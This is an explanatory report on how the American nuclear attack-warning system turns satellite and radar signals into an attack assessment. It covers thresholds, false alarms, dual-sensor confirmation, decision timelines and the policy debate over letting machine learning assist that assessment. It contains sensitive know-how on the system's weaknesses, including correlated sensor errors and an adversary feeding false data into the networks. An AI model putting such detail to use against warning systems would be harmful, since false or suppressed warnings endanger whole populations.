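# Automated attack assessment and how it could frame nuclear threat assessment conferences

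## The American system for warning of a nuclear attack

Integrated tactical warning and attack assessment (ITW/AA) is the certified network of sensors, processing centres and command posts with which the United States and Canada detect a missile, air or space attack and describe it to their leaders. "Tactical warning" means warning that an attack has already begun, as opposed to intelligence that one may be coming. The two countries built the first parts of the system in the 1950s, as radar lines to detect Soviet bombers. From 1970 the United States added infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust and usually give the first sign of a launch.

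Much of how the network operates is secret. The fullest public description is an instruction issued on 26 September 2011 by US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Strategic Command released a redacted copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a research group. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) works through the instruction's 111 pages and warns that newer rules may have replaced it. Parts of the instruction are out of date because in 2019 the United States set up a Space Command and a Space Force, which took over much of the satellite work that had belonged to Strategic Command and the Air Force.

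The 2011 instruction requires ITW/AA to supply "unambiguous, timely, accurate, and continuous" information to the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Canadian government, a British operations centre and certain military commanders, in peacetime and throughout a war. Its "survivable" parts may slow down under attack but should otherwise work until an enemy physically destroys them. Its "endurable" parts should last through every phase of a nuclear war, with performance declining gradually as damage mounts.

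A separate network, the Theater Event System, uses some of the same satellites to warn forces abroad of shorter-range missiles. Commanders there have chosen speed over certainty and accept more false reports, because short missile flights leave little time for checking. Strategic Command chose certainty over speed for ITW/AA, but Hayes doubts that anyone can fully carry out that choice. Real information usually arrives degraded, and he thinks that designing systems and decisions around unambiguous information is "likely often misleading if not delusional".

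The word "certified" in the definition refers to an actual approval process. Strategic Command certifies satellite data for use in ITW/AA, and one of its offices strictly controls the network's design and procedures, using review and configuration boards to prevent uncoordinated changes. A machine-learning component would presumably have to go before the same boards.

### From the sensor sites to the president

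Crews at the sensor sites are the first people to see a possible launch. In 2011 these sites included the satellite control station at Buckley in Colorado and large radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and England.

Their reports go to the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. A section of the NORAD command centre called the Missile and Space Domain then matches the reports from different sensors, works out the characteristics of the attack and makes a recommendation. NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is a joint US-Canadian command. Its commander must decide whether the event is an attack on North America and warn both governments. This decision is called the attack assessment, and the commander is personally accountable for it.

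Strategic Command has an interest in the result because it would carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons and because it needs warning to save its own forces from destruction on the ground. In 2011, its commander was also to assess a missile event if the responsible command could not.

The National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon links these headquarters to the political leadership. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), its staff worked in five rotating teams that monitored crises, assembled and analysed information and briefed decision-makers. The NMCC also convenes emergency telephone conferences about a possible attack. The Cold War system had three, each with more senior participants than the last. The chain ends with the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

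### Half an hour, or less

An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) divides the flight into three phases. The engines burn for about 3 to 5 minutes, producing exhaust bright enough for the satellites to detect. The missile and its warhead then coast through space for up to 20 minutes. Re-entry generally takes less than a minute.

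Submarines can shorten these times by firing from closer in. Public estimates for a missile launched from near the American coast are usually around 10 to 15 minutes, but the figure depends heavily on the submarine's position and the target. A coastal city such as Washington could have much less time than a missile field in Montana.

Detection, checking and communication all take up part of a missile's flight time. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, estimates that this could leave less than 20 minutes to decide on retaliation. A launch from a nearby submarine might leave almost no time.

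Strategic Command says that warning supports decisions about situational awareness, force survival, force employment and reconstitution. To help forces survive, bombers and the aircraft that serve as flying command posts can take off before warheads reach their bases. American bombers have not stood on daily alert since 1991, so this would save many of them only if a crisis had already led commanders to arm and crew them. The president and those next in line can leave Washington or move to protected sites. All of these steps are reversible, though Russia or China might notice the bombers taking off and draw conclusions from it.

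"Force employment" includes launching missiles, which cannot be recalled. Missiles in silos cannot move, so a president who waits for the first explosions may lose a large part of them. The alternative is to launch them while the attacking missiles are still in flight. Higgins calls this a launch-on-warning policy, while American officials have preferred to speak of an option to launch under attack, which a president may decline. In either case, the order would be based on sensor data, possibly before any warhead had exploded.

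Missile defence requires another decision while the attack is still being assessed. Interceptors in Alaska and California have to reach an incoming warhead while it is still coasting, so someone has to release them within minutes. Hensley and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the president had delegated that authority to US Northern Command. The officer who heads Northern Command also heads NORAD, so one person may have to assess an attack and fire at it in the same few minutes.

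### What an assessment has to answer

These decisions call for answers to three questions. Is the attack real? How large is it? What is it aimed at?

The attack assessment answers the first question. A satellite may detect a real rocket carrying a research payload, or sunlight reflected off a cloud, or a computer may display missiles that no sensor has detected. The attack characterization answers the other two questions by giving the launch points, the number and type of missiles, the predicted impact points and the likely targets. The two judgments depend on each other. Officers who see a single missile coming from an odd direction have reason to doubt that a major power has started a war, while several hundred missiles heading for silos and command posts look like the attack that planners have long feared.

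The size and targets of an attack also shape the response. One warhead falling towards a city poses no threat to the silos, so the president would lose no missiles by waiting to learn who fired it and why. A large attack on the missile fields, however, creates pressure to launch before impact. An error in the warhead count or predicted targets could therefore push a president towards an irreversible launch, even if officers are right that something has been fired. Sensors also can't measure intent, so officers have to infer it from the pattern of the attack and what else they know about world events at the time.

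### Where a machine could enter

In 2000, the psychologists and engineers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing automation by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting on the choice. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. In nuclear warning, satellites and radars acquire the information. Attack assessment belongs to the second stage, analysis, because it involves working out what their readings mean. In the third stage the president decides how to respond, and in the fourth the order is transmitted and the weapons are launched. The second stage was already partly automated in 1985, when radar computers calculated predicted impact points, but people still made the final judgment about whether the calculated picture was true.

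Machine learning could take over some of that last part. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, such as reporting a launch if a heat source has a certain brightness and moves in a certain way for a certain number of seconds. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. The model may detect patterns that no programmer would have thought to write down. But it may have no rule that an officer could read and check, and its accuracy on a new case depends on how closely that case resembles the examples.

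The last point is a problem for nuclear war. At a debate covered in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, asked what data anyone would use to train such a system, since no state has fought a nuclear war with missiles. His opponent Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that if software can classify a launch and work out its flight path sooner, the president has more time to decide. Both were discussing analysis, and neither wanted a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

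Scharre also worried that people using the system might show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. If a model reported an attack with high confidence while a radar that should be tracking the missiles showed nothing, an officer with this bias would explain away the empty radar screen. Scharre thought a good peacetime record would make this worse, because years of correct answers could lead people to stop thinking for themselves just before a crisis unlike anything in the training data. Higgins similarly expects people who work with AI often to watch it less closely and hesitate to override it.

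### What governments have promised

The broadest American commitment is in the Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. Under it, a person will stay "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the president" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Common Dreams quoted this wording in 2023, when four members of Congress introduced a bill to write the policy into law. An attack assessment is part of "informing" the president's decision, so on a plain reading the commitment covers the second stage as well as the third and fourth.

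It is much less clear what the promise requires there. An officer who checks a model's conclusion against the radar tracks before endorsing it is in the loop. Arguably, so is an officer who approves a conclusion that he has not tested and has no practical way to reject. This second kind of approval is ratification, and the 2022 wording seems to allow it.

Later commitments are narrower. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House summary of the meeting. They made no promise about warning of an attack. Higgins paraphrases the commitment as human control over nuclear weapons, which makes it sound broader than it was.

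Congress acted the next month, with Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's database entry on the law, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, the section makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter the way forces validate orders, and that presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons should still require positive human action. The heading describes the section as a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that is much weaker than a prohibition. The section also leaves assessment open to AI, at least in the view of Encode, a group that helped to write it. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the measure as allowing AI in early warning while keeping human judgment for the use of the weapons.

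Members of Congress have tried to go further in 2026, again mostly on the launch decision. A bill described in the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) would prohibit the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons and leave the launch decision solely with the commander in chief. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. It covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. Its draft also sets general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, including requirements for human supervision, a means of intervening and adequate monitoring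 data for the people in control. These rules would help an officer facing a doubtful assessment if they applied to warning systems, but the committee wrote them largely for the use of force. For example, they require records of how a system selected its targets.

Gillibrand's own bill comes closer to covering the assessment. The *SAM AI Bill* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) defines "high-consequence" applications to include decision support in time-sensitive military operations and uses relating to nuclear command, control and communications, a term that normally includes early warning. But it is a stand-alone bill, and the committee's draft mostly follows a different one. Even that draft was some way from becoming law on 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version that the full House had passed with a Senate version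 that had passed only in committee.

Diplomacy with China has produced broader, less detailed language. In September 2026 Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey asked President Donald Trump to seek Xi's commitment to human control of nuclear launch decisions (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His remarks, as reported by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not specifically address nuclear weapons and did not mention warning. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement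 would work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published that same month, treats human launch authority as a broad political principle that governments have yet to turn into operational safeguards.

Apart from the word "informing" in 2022, governments have promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons and its execution. A president could keep every power these promises describe and still be told, with perhaps ten minutes left, that several hundred missiles are heading for the silos, based on a model's output that nobody on the call has tested. A human would give the order that followed, but it is unclear whether that decision would be free if a machine had already determined the fact on which it rested.

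## How sensor signals become a missile report

An attack warning usually begins as a hot spot detected by a satellite's infrared sensor. Computers and a crew in Colorado turn the hot spot into a short message that gives a launch point, a heading, a missile type and a time. People later in the warning process work mostly from that message and its updates, so the crew's choices in the first minute or two limit what anyone else can question.

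### Detecting the rocket from orbit

The satellites have changed since the 2011 instruction. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970 (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), now does most of the work. Albon (2025) reported a delay to the first satellite of the next generation in *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, and in October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to bring the new network into service.

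The main SBIRS satellites orbit in step with the Earth's rotation, so each always views the same region. Each carries one sensor that operators can point at a chosen area and another that they cannot redirect, according to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the units that run the satellites and radars. These satellites have a poor view of the far north, where Russian submarines patrol. Other SBIRS sensors follow elongated orbits that take them high over the Arctic, but each covers a limited area for only part of the time.

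One satellite can measure only the direction of a rocket, which could be anywhere along that line of sight. To estimate its position, the computer typically has to assume how quickly that kind of missile climbs, so getting the type wrong can also make the position wrong. With stereo coverage, a second satellite views the rocket from a different angle. The rocket must be where the two lines of sight meet, and a series of these points gives its speed and heading in three dimensions. Hayes quotes a rule in the 2011 instruction that an area counted as "green", or fully covered for theatre warning, only if it had 100 percent stereo coverage.

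SBIRS also calculates the weakest signal it can detect in each area at that moment. Crews compare this with the dimmest missile they expect to see there. The comparison matters most for small battlefield rockets. An intercontinental missile burns much brighter and longer, so the satellites are unlikely to miss one in plain view. It is harder to determine what the missile is and where it is going.

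### Detection, discrimination and notification

The satellite readings go to the control station at Buckley. A second station elsewhere in Colorado serves as a full backup, and a third is designed to keep working amid the effects of nuclear explosions. The 2011 instruction divides warning into three roles.

Detection means picking out a real event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and background noise, which includes the aurora, sun glare and electronic interference. Discrimination means using the event's location, heading and other features to judge whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means telling command centres, by computer or by voice, who launched what, when and where.

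A crew makes a detection error if it reports sunlight as a rocket, and a discrimination error if it reports a harmless research rocket as a threat. The instruction ties performance in each role to the rate of anomalous reports. Operators can adjust the balance, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Oddly, the same passage attributes the best detection to "eliminating anomalous event reporting". The first statement is the realistic one, because some rockets and natural signals look alike.

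To identify the missile, the crew and its computers compare the event with stored profiles of known missiles, which typically cover brightness, burn time and flight path. The rules for theatre warning appear in U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), a heavily redacted directive. In 2004 a working group maintained the list of profiles and the areas where they applied. Strategic Command based its definitions of a valid event on past operational launches and treated these definitions as general guidelines. That is sensible for familiar missiles, but the definitions would presumably fit a new missile, or an old one on an unusual path, less well.

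The crew then classifies the launch largely by its location and heading. The 2011 instruction defines a threat as any missile event that could endanger North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces or allies. It covers planned American and Canadian launches separately, classifying them in advance by whether the sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. The crew needs advance notice of launches as well as a clear view of them, because a plume similar to that of a routine test from Florida could mean an emergency if it rose without notice from the Barents Sea.

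Crews do this sorting every day. Hayes says that a quiet shift at Buckley involves between six and 20 missiles, and that hundreds may be fired in a day during wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran. Crews therefore get plenty of practice with real launches, almost none of which are related to an attack on North America.

### What the operator has to do

Computers handled much of this process long before anyone proposed using machine learning for it. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, describes radars in California and Massachusetts that automatically detected objects and began tracking them. By 2011, software also combined satellite readings into event reports and removed duplicate messages. Machine-learning filters could extend this automation by grouping faint signals into tracks.

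Under the 2004 directive, crews still had to review each theatre report for validity before releasing it. In peacetime, the operator had to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice, and the 2011 instruction kept this rule. Hayes stresses that this differs from the two-person rule, under which two people must agree. Because one operator performs both actions, the rule protects against accidental release but does little to stop an operator who mistakenly believes a missile is real.

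In a crisis or war, the site commander could reduce the requirement to a single action. This saves perhaps a second or two, but it removes the protection when an accidental message could do the most harm. The two documents set out this rule for theatre reports. Much less is public about the release of strategic reports, and under the 2011 definition of detection, "the sensor system and or operator" may release a notification. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a person approves every message before it leaves a sensor site.

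If a theatre crew released a false report, it had to send a cancellation at once and announce the mistake by voice. If it reported the same missile twice under different track numbers, it had to cancel one of the messages. If the system was producing false data, the crew could shut down its outgoing messages until someone fixed the problem. But a missed missile is the only error that both documents call a "mission failure". An unsure operator has a good reason to release a report, because he knows he can withdraw it if it is false but cannot undo a missed missile.

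### Following the missile by radar

The satellites lose most of the signal when the engines stop. Radar can detect the missile and its warheads without exhaust, but only after they rise above the radar's horizon. The first satellite report therefore goes out before radar detects anything.

All six warning radars in the 2011 instruction were still in service in 2022, according to Space Operations Command. By then the older models in Massachusetts and Alaska had been upgraded to the same type as those in California, Greenland and England. A seventh radar, in the Aleutian Islands, supported missile defence, tracked objects in space and gathered intelligence, but had no formal warning role. The command was also preparing to operate a new missile-defence radar in Alaska remotely from California.

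A radar repeatedly measures an object's position and velocity. Once the engines have stopped, gravity almost entirely determines the object's path, so a computer can use these measurements to estimate where it was launched and where and when it will land. Radars in Greenland and Alaska already did all of this in 1985, according to Marsh. An early forecast may cover a wide area because a small error in velocity can shift the predicted impact point considerably over thousands of kilometres, but the forecast improves with more measurements. A warhead that can manoeuvre may also depart from the predicted path.

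A person or program then has to decide whether the radar object is the missile that the satellites detected. Turner (1969) explained the difficulty in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The computer uses the satellite data to predict what the radar should detect several minutes later, then looks for a match. Because the prediction will be slightly wrong, strict matching leaves more real events unconfirmed, but loose matching makes it easier to mistake two unrelated signals for confirmation of each other. Dual phenomenology, the practice of seeking confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, depends on matching the signals correctly.

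### Choosing a threshold

Every automatic detector needs a threshold, the level at which a signal becomes a report. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector more likely to miss a real attack. Marsh applied the same tradeoff to retaliation, where the two errors are failing to strike back during an attack and striking back when there is none. Marsh argued that reducing one error always increases the other, which is true for a given set of sensors, but better sensors or independent evidence can reduce both.

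Turner calculated the effect for a hypothetical automatic system that counts the launches detected in any five-minute period and issues a warning when the count reaches 11. Suppose an enemy fires 20 missiles within five minutes and the sensors have a 70 percent chance of detecting each one, so that they detect 14 on average. Suppose natural events also cause 20 false detections an hour, at random times. The system will then miss about 5 percent of such attacks and issue about three false warnings every two years.

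Engineers could lower the brightness at which a signal counts as a launch. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors then detect 16 of the 20 missiles on average, and that false detections rise by half, to 30 an hour. By Turner's formulas, the chance of missing the attack would fall to about 0.3 percent, but the system would issue about 57 false warnings a year, nearly forty times as many as before. False warnings increase much faster than false detections because a warning requires 11 detections within the same five minutes, and a modest increase in the frequency of detections makes that coincidence far more likely.

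The engineers could instead leave the sensors alone and change the count that triggers a warning. With the original 70 percent detection rate and 20 false detections an hour, the results are:

| Detections needed in five minutes | Chance of missing a 20-missile attack | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 23 percent | About one in 30 years |
| 11 | 5 percent | About three every two years |
| 9 | 0.5 percent | About 49 a year |

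Technical grounds alone can't settle how many detected launches should be required to trigger a warning. Turner thought that two false warnings a year might be tolerable if they only put forces on alert and another system had to confirm the attack before anyone took more serious action. The same rate would be intolerable if each warning launched missiles. Raising the required count also allows a larger attack to occur without triggering a warning. Turner pointed out that if sensors improved enough to detect 99 percent of launches, engineers might be tempted to raise the count to 19, and an enemy could then fire 18 missiles without setting off the warning.

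These calculations assume that false detections occur independently, which may be their weakest assumption. If two sensors pick up the same flash of sunlight and the computer fails to connect their readings, it counts two launches. Turner calculated that failing to connect about one such pair in 40 would roughly double the number of false warnings. At about 20 false detections an hour, the system would give two false warnings a year if all the detections were independent, about 150 if they all came in pairs and more than 1,000 if they came in threes. Adding sensors can therefore make false warnings more common unless the software reliably recognises when several sensors are responding to the same event.

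Unlike Turner's system, the real American system has to report single launches, because North Korea might fire only one missile. It therefore has no minimum count of 11 to protect leaders from one bad detection, so more of the protection has to come from the crew, the radars and the officers who compare their reports.

### Speed abroad and certainty at home

Theatre commanders choose a low threshold because they put speed first. Troops who get an early warning can try to intercept the missile or leave the buildings in its path. If the warning is false, they usually lose some time and sleep. The 2011 instruction confusingly calls this approach "assured" warning. Even a hurried theatre message must include an estimated time of impact and either an impact point or an area at risk, with refinements to follow.

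The voice procedure also puts speed first. The crew that detects a launch opens the First Detect First Report call, which is separate from the emergency conferences held for national leaders. The crew reads from a script that gives the country of launch and, where required, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain then asks other crews for their information, discards anything known to be false and gives a summary. Under the 2011 instruction, the center must tell theatre users the true nature of the event while also "providing a 'worst case' scenario", which is a useful starting point for a soldier deciding whether to take shelter.

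Satellite data alone are a dangerous starting point for a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The instruction says there is "little room for error" in strategic warning, and Space Operations Command's 2022 directive acknowledges that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Certainty has to come from combining them with radar and other information, but radar may not be available in the first minutes.

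The two kinds of warning are not fully separate, because the Buckley station processes the satellite data for both. One error listed in the 2011 instruction is reporting a theatre missile as a "Combined Early Warning" event, or the reverse. The instruction calls correct classification critical because it prompts actions at the strategic level. Hayes worries that a regional mistake could now spread through a centralised warning system in seconds, whereas the looser connections of the 1980s might have contained it. He gives no example of this happening, but the shared satellites and control station make it plausible.

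### What drops out on the way

A warning system has to throw information away, because nobody could use the full stream of sensor readings in the time available. Several kinds of information disappear or shrink before a report reaches senior officers:

- Weak signals fall below the detection threshold. Turner described sensors that send to the ground only the readings most likely to contain a launch. With that design, crews cannot go back and examine the rest.
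- Objects that match known satellites drop out of the search for missiles, and launches that pose no threat drop out of the threat picture. This removes a great deal of clutter, provided that the match is right.
- Weak or conflicting tracks may never join a confirmed event. In Turner's scheme, reports from two systems could end up fully verified, partly verified, ambiguous, unverified or impossible to verify. A single line on a display can easily hide those distinctions.
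- Duplicate messages disappear by design. Sensor sites send the same report over a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving computer deletes the second copy. Someone who sees two messages may have one observation delivered twice.
- Doubt about the missile's type shrinks to a label. Crews can correct the label in a later message, but others may already have acted on the first one. The 2004 voice script allowed a crew to give a range of headings and had no line for how confident it was.
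- Gaps in coverage turn into colours. The 2011 instruction rates a sensor system "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come, so an officer who sees green may not realise that up to a quarter of that area is uncovered.

Some of the readings and tracks behind a report remain available. The 2004 directive let users request what appears to have been a search of recorded satellite data for a particular place and a 30-minute period. The results would show which satellites had detected the event, how strong the signal was and whether it had moved. This could help an officer who doubted a report, but probably not quickly enough with missiles 20 minutes away. The crews who knew the data best might not be available to help either. While they were still reporting a theatre launch, Cheyenne Mountain would ask the Pentagon to open a separate conference for command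 centres and senior authorities, in which the directive gave the crews no role.

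## How reports become a judgment of an attack's reality, size and targets

A missile report describes a single event. A commander then has to decide whether that event, alone or with others, amounts to an attack.

### Who makes the judgment

Under the 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, the NORAD commander assesses attacks "on North America only", while commanders elsewhere "provide situation updates" on attacks against American forces and allies in their own regions. Unlike an assessment, which commits a particular officer to an answer, an update tells leaders what is happening. The quoted rules do not settle who would formally assess a missile heading for Hawaii. The instruction lists Hawaii beside North America among the places that a missile may threaten, but Hawaii lies in the Pacific commander's region.

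Canadians at NORAD help determine whether a missile is an attack or something else, such as a research launch. They then return to watching for further launches while the United States alone decides whether to fire interceptors. NORAD's deputy commander, a Canadian, described this division of labour to a parliamentary committee in 2017, in testimony published by openparliament.ca.

The first assessment of a launch may come from someone more junior than the commander. In 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the duty officer in charge at Cheyenne Mountain contacted the sensor sites and quickly told the other command posts whether a launch threatened North America.

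Strategic Command serves as the backup when NORAD cannot assess an attack, possibly because a warhead has hit NORAD's headquarters. Strategic Command would then both judge the attack and carry out any retaliation. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) recommended that one command not both judge an attack and manage the response. They found nobody who wanted to combine the two jobs, since both would fall at a time of "incredible tension and pressure" and call for different considerations, but they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question. Their objection makes the backup role harder to defend, though without it the president would have no assessment at all.

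### The possible answers and the time allowed

According to Marsh, the NORAD commander in 1985 rated an assessment as high or low confidence, and reported high confidence if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat. *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites the same page of Marsh's thesis for a stricter rule, that more than one radar had to confirm the launch, but Marsh's wording does not require that. Under either rule, the rating depended on confirmations and was not an estimate of probability. "Low confidence" could therefore describe a probable false alarm, or a real attack that only one sensor had detected so far.

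By 2011 at least some assessments took a yes-or-no form. The instruction requires a separate assessment of every nuclear detonation (NUDET), "regardless of whether previous strategic missile events or NUDETs were assessed as YES". It is unclear whether a confidence level accompanied the yes. Popular accounts often describe four levels (no, low, medium and high confidence), but neither Marsh's thesis nor the 2011 rules that Hayes quotes include such a scale. Officers may use a different scale today.

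Marsh also gives a timetable, built for a model of the warning system. Its figures are plausible estimates from 1985, not official deadlines. Apart from the last row, they show minutes after launch:

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite report complete | 2 | 2 |
| System labels the event a threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
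| A second kind of sensor detects the missile | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Minutes left for the president to decide | 17 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The last row assumes that crews need three minutes to carry out a launch order. If they need six, the president has 14 to 18 minutes against land-based missiles and no time against submarine-launched ones.

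The commander's judgment takes only about 30 seconds of this. Most of the time before it is spent waiting for the second sensor. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, an American president facing land-based missiles most likely has about 15 minutes to decide under a policy of launch under attack and about 20 under launch on warning. The ranges around those figures differ by three to seven minutes, which matches Marsh's estimate of the wait for a second detection, so the difference is presumably the time needed for confirmation. A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, which leaves room for that wait. For a submarine missile, the most likely decision time is effectively zero under launch under attack and just over three minutes under launch on warning, so waiting for confirmation uses up all the time to decide. Marsh adds that a submarine missile on a flattened path takes longer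 to come into a radar's view, which delays confirmation further.

### Whether the attack is real

Officers first need to know whether the sensor behind a report is working. In 1985 operators at Cheyenne Mountain telephoned the sensor site to ask whether its own screen showed the same report. If it did not, they looked for a fault between the site and the mountain.

They also need to know which other sensors could have detected the missile. The 2011 instruction uses the colour ratings for infrared and radar coverage to judge "warning coverage", the ability to detect a launch with both. A commander can therefore know in advance whether one type of sensor could confirm a detection by the other.

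Radar coverage depends on some old machinery. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) found that some sites had been operating since the 1960s and that not all spare parts met the system's specifications. Air Force staff repaired or altered parts to keep the radars running. No single person or organisation in the Air Force was responsible for making sure the sites were funded, upgraded and maintained. The figures on how often each radar failed are redacted. Later upgrades in Massachusetts and Alaska may well have improved conditions there.

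Dual phenomenology, which Hart and Goldwater called a "fundamental and critical design feature", works because infrared satellites and radars tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Conversely, in October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body about to fall from orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact, but there was no launch for an infrared satellite to detect.

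In 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no significant action followed a satellite sighting until another source had verified it, unless a single source provided early and "substantial" evidence. The article does not define "substantial", but the exception presumably covered a very large number of satellite detections, which commanders would not want to ignore for another seven minutes.

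Even perfect agreement between a satellite and a radar proves only that a missile is flying. The radars "independently confirm", in the Inspector General's phrase, whether a launch is an inbound threat. Radar can measure whether a missile is inbound, but not whether anyone meant it as an attack. In 1995, Russian leaders faced what looked like a possible American submarine missile but was a Norwegian research rocket, and more sensors would only have confirmed that the rocket existed.

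### What a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a second report should add to the first. It starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds of an attack before any sensor has reported. Each report multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such a report during an attack divided by its chance when there is no attack:

odds after both reports = prior odds × satellite's ratio × radar's ratio

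All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that the prior odds of an attack on an ordinary day are 1 to 100,000, and that a satellite is 1,000 times more likely to report a missile during an attack than without one. A satellite report then raises the odds only to 1 to 100, so the report is still almost certainly false. If a radar also reports the missile, with the same ratio and completely independently of the satellite, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of an attack.

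If whatever misled the satellite sometimes misleads the radar too, the radar's ratio has to be calculated from cases in which the satellite has already reported. For example, if one in ten false satellite reports is accompanied by a false radar report, the radar's ratio falls from 1,000 to about 10, and the final odds fall to 1 to 10. The officer's screen might still show the same satellite detection and radar confirmation as before.

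Even a much rarer shared cause of false reports would weaken the radar evidence. If only one false satellite report in a hundred came with a false radar report, the radar's likelihood ratio would be about 90 and the odds of an attack would be roughly even.

| Illustrative case | Prior odds | Satellite's ratio | Radar's ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 1 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91 percent |
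| Rare shared cause | 1 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 90 | About even | 47 percent |
| Common shared cause | 1 to 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 to 10 | 9 percent |
| Common shared cause, in a crisis | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 91 percent |

Dual phenomenology protects against false alarms only to the extent that the two sensors' errors are independent. Using sensors that rely on different physics removes some shared causes of error, such as sunlight, but many remain. A real but harmless rocket triggers both sensors every time. Software that matches tracks too loosely can pair a reflection with an unrelated object. A radar operator who knows that a satellite has just reported a launch may be readier to believe a faint track. DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, warns that an enemy could interfere with the networks that carry sensor data to NORAD and feed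 the command false information, which could corrupt both kinds of report at once.

A fault can also arise after the sensors have collected their data. In June 1980 a failed chip in NORAD's communications equipment sent other command posts false missile counts that no sensor had produced. Dual phenomenology protects against such a fault only if someone compares the counts with the sensor data.

When radars detect nothing, that is evidence against an attack, but an officer needs to know their coverage to judge how strong the evidence is. Suppose that in a crisis a satellite report has brought the odds of a single-missile attack to even, and that the radars detect every missile in the part of the threat area they cover. If they cover three quarters of the area and detect nothing, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 4. If they cover only one quarter, the odds fall to 3 to 4.

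### The judgment that no sensor supplies

The last two rows of the table use the same weak sensor evidence, but raising the prior odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:1,000 turns a probable false alarm into a probable attack. The prior is a political judgment that no satellite or radar measures. It comes from intelligence reports, the news and a commander's view of what a foreign government might do.

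NORAD made this judgment a formal part of its procedures, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence. Marsh's rule, by contrast, requires two families of sensors. Blair recognized that under the rule he described, a tense month and one false satellite report could together produce a high-confidence warning of a Soviet attack.

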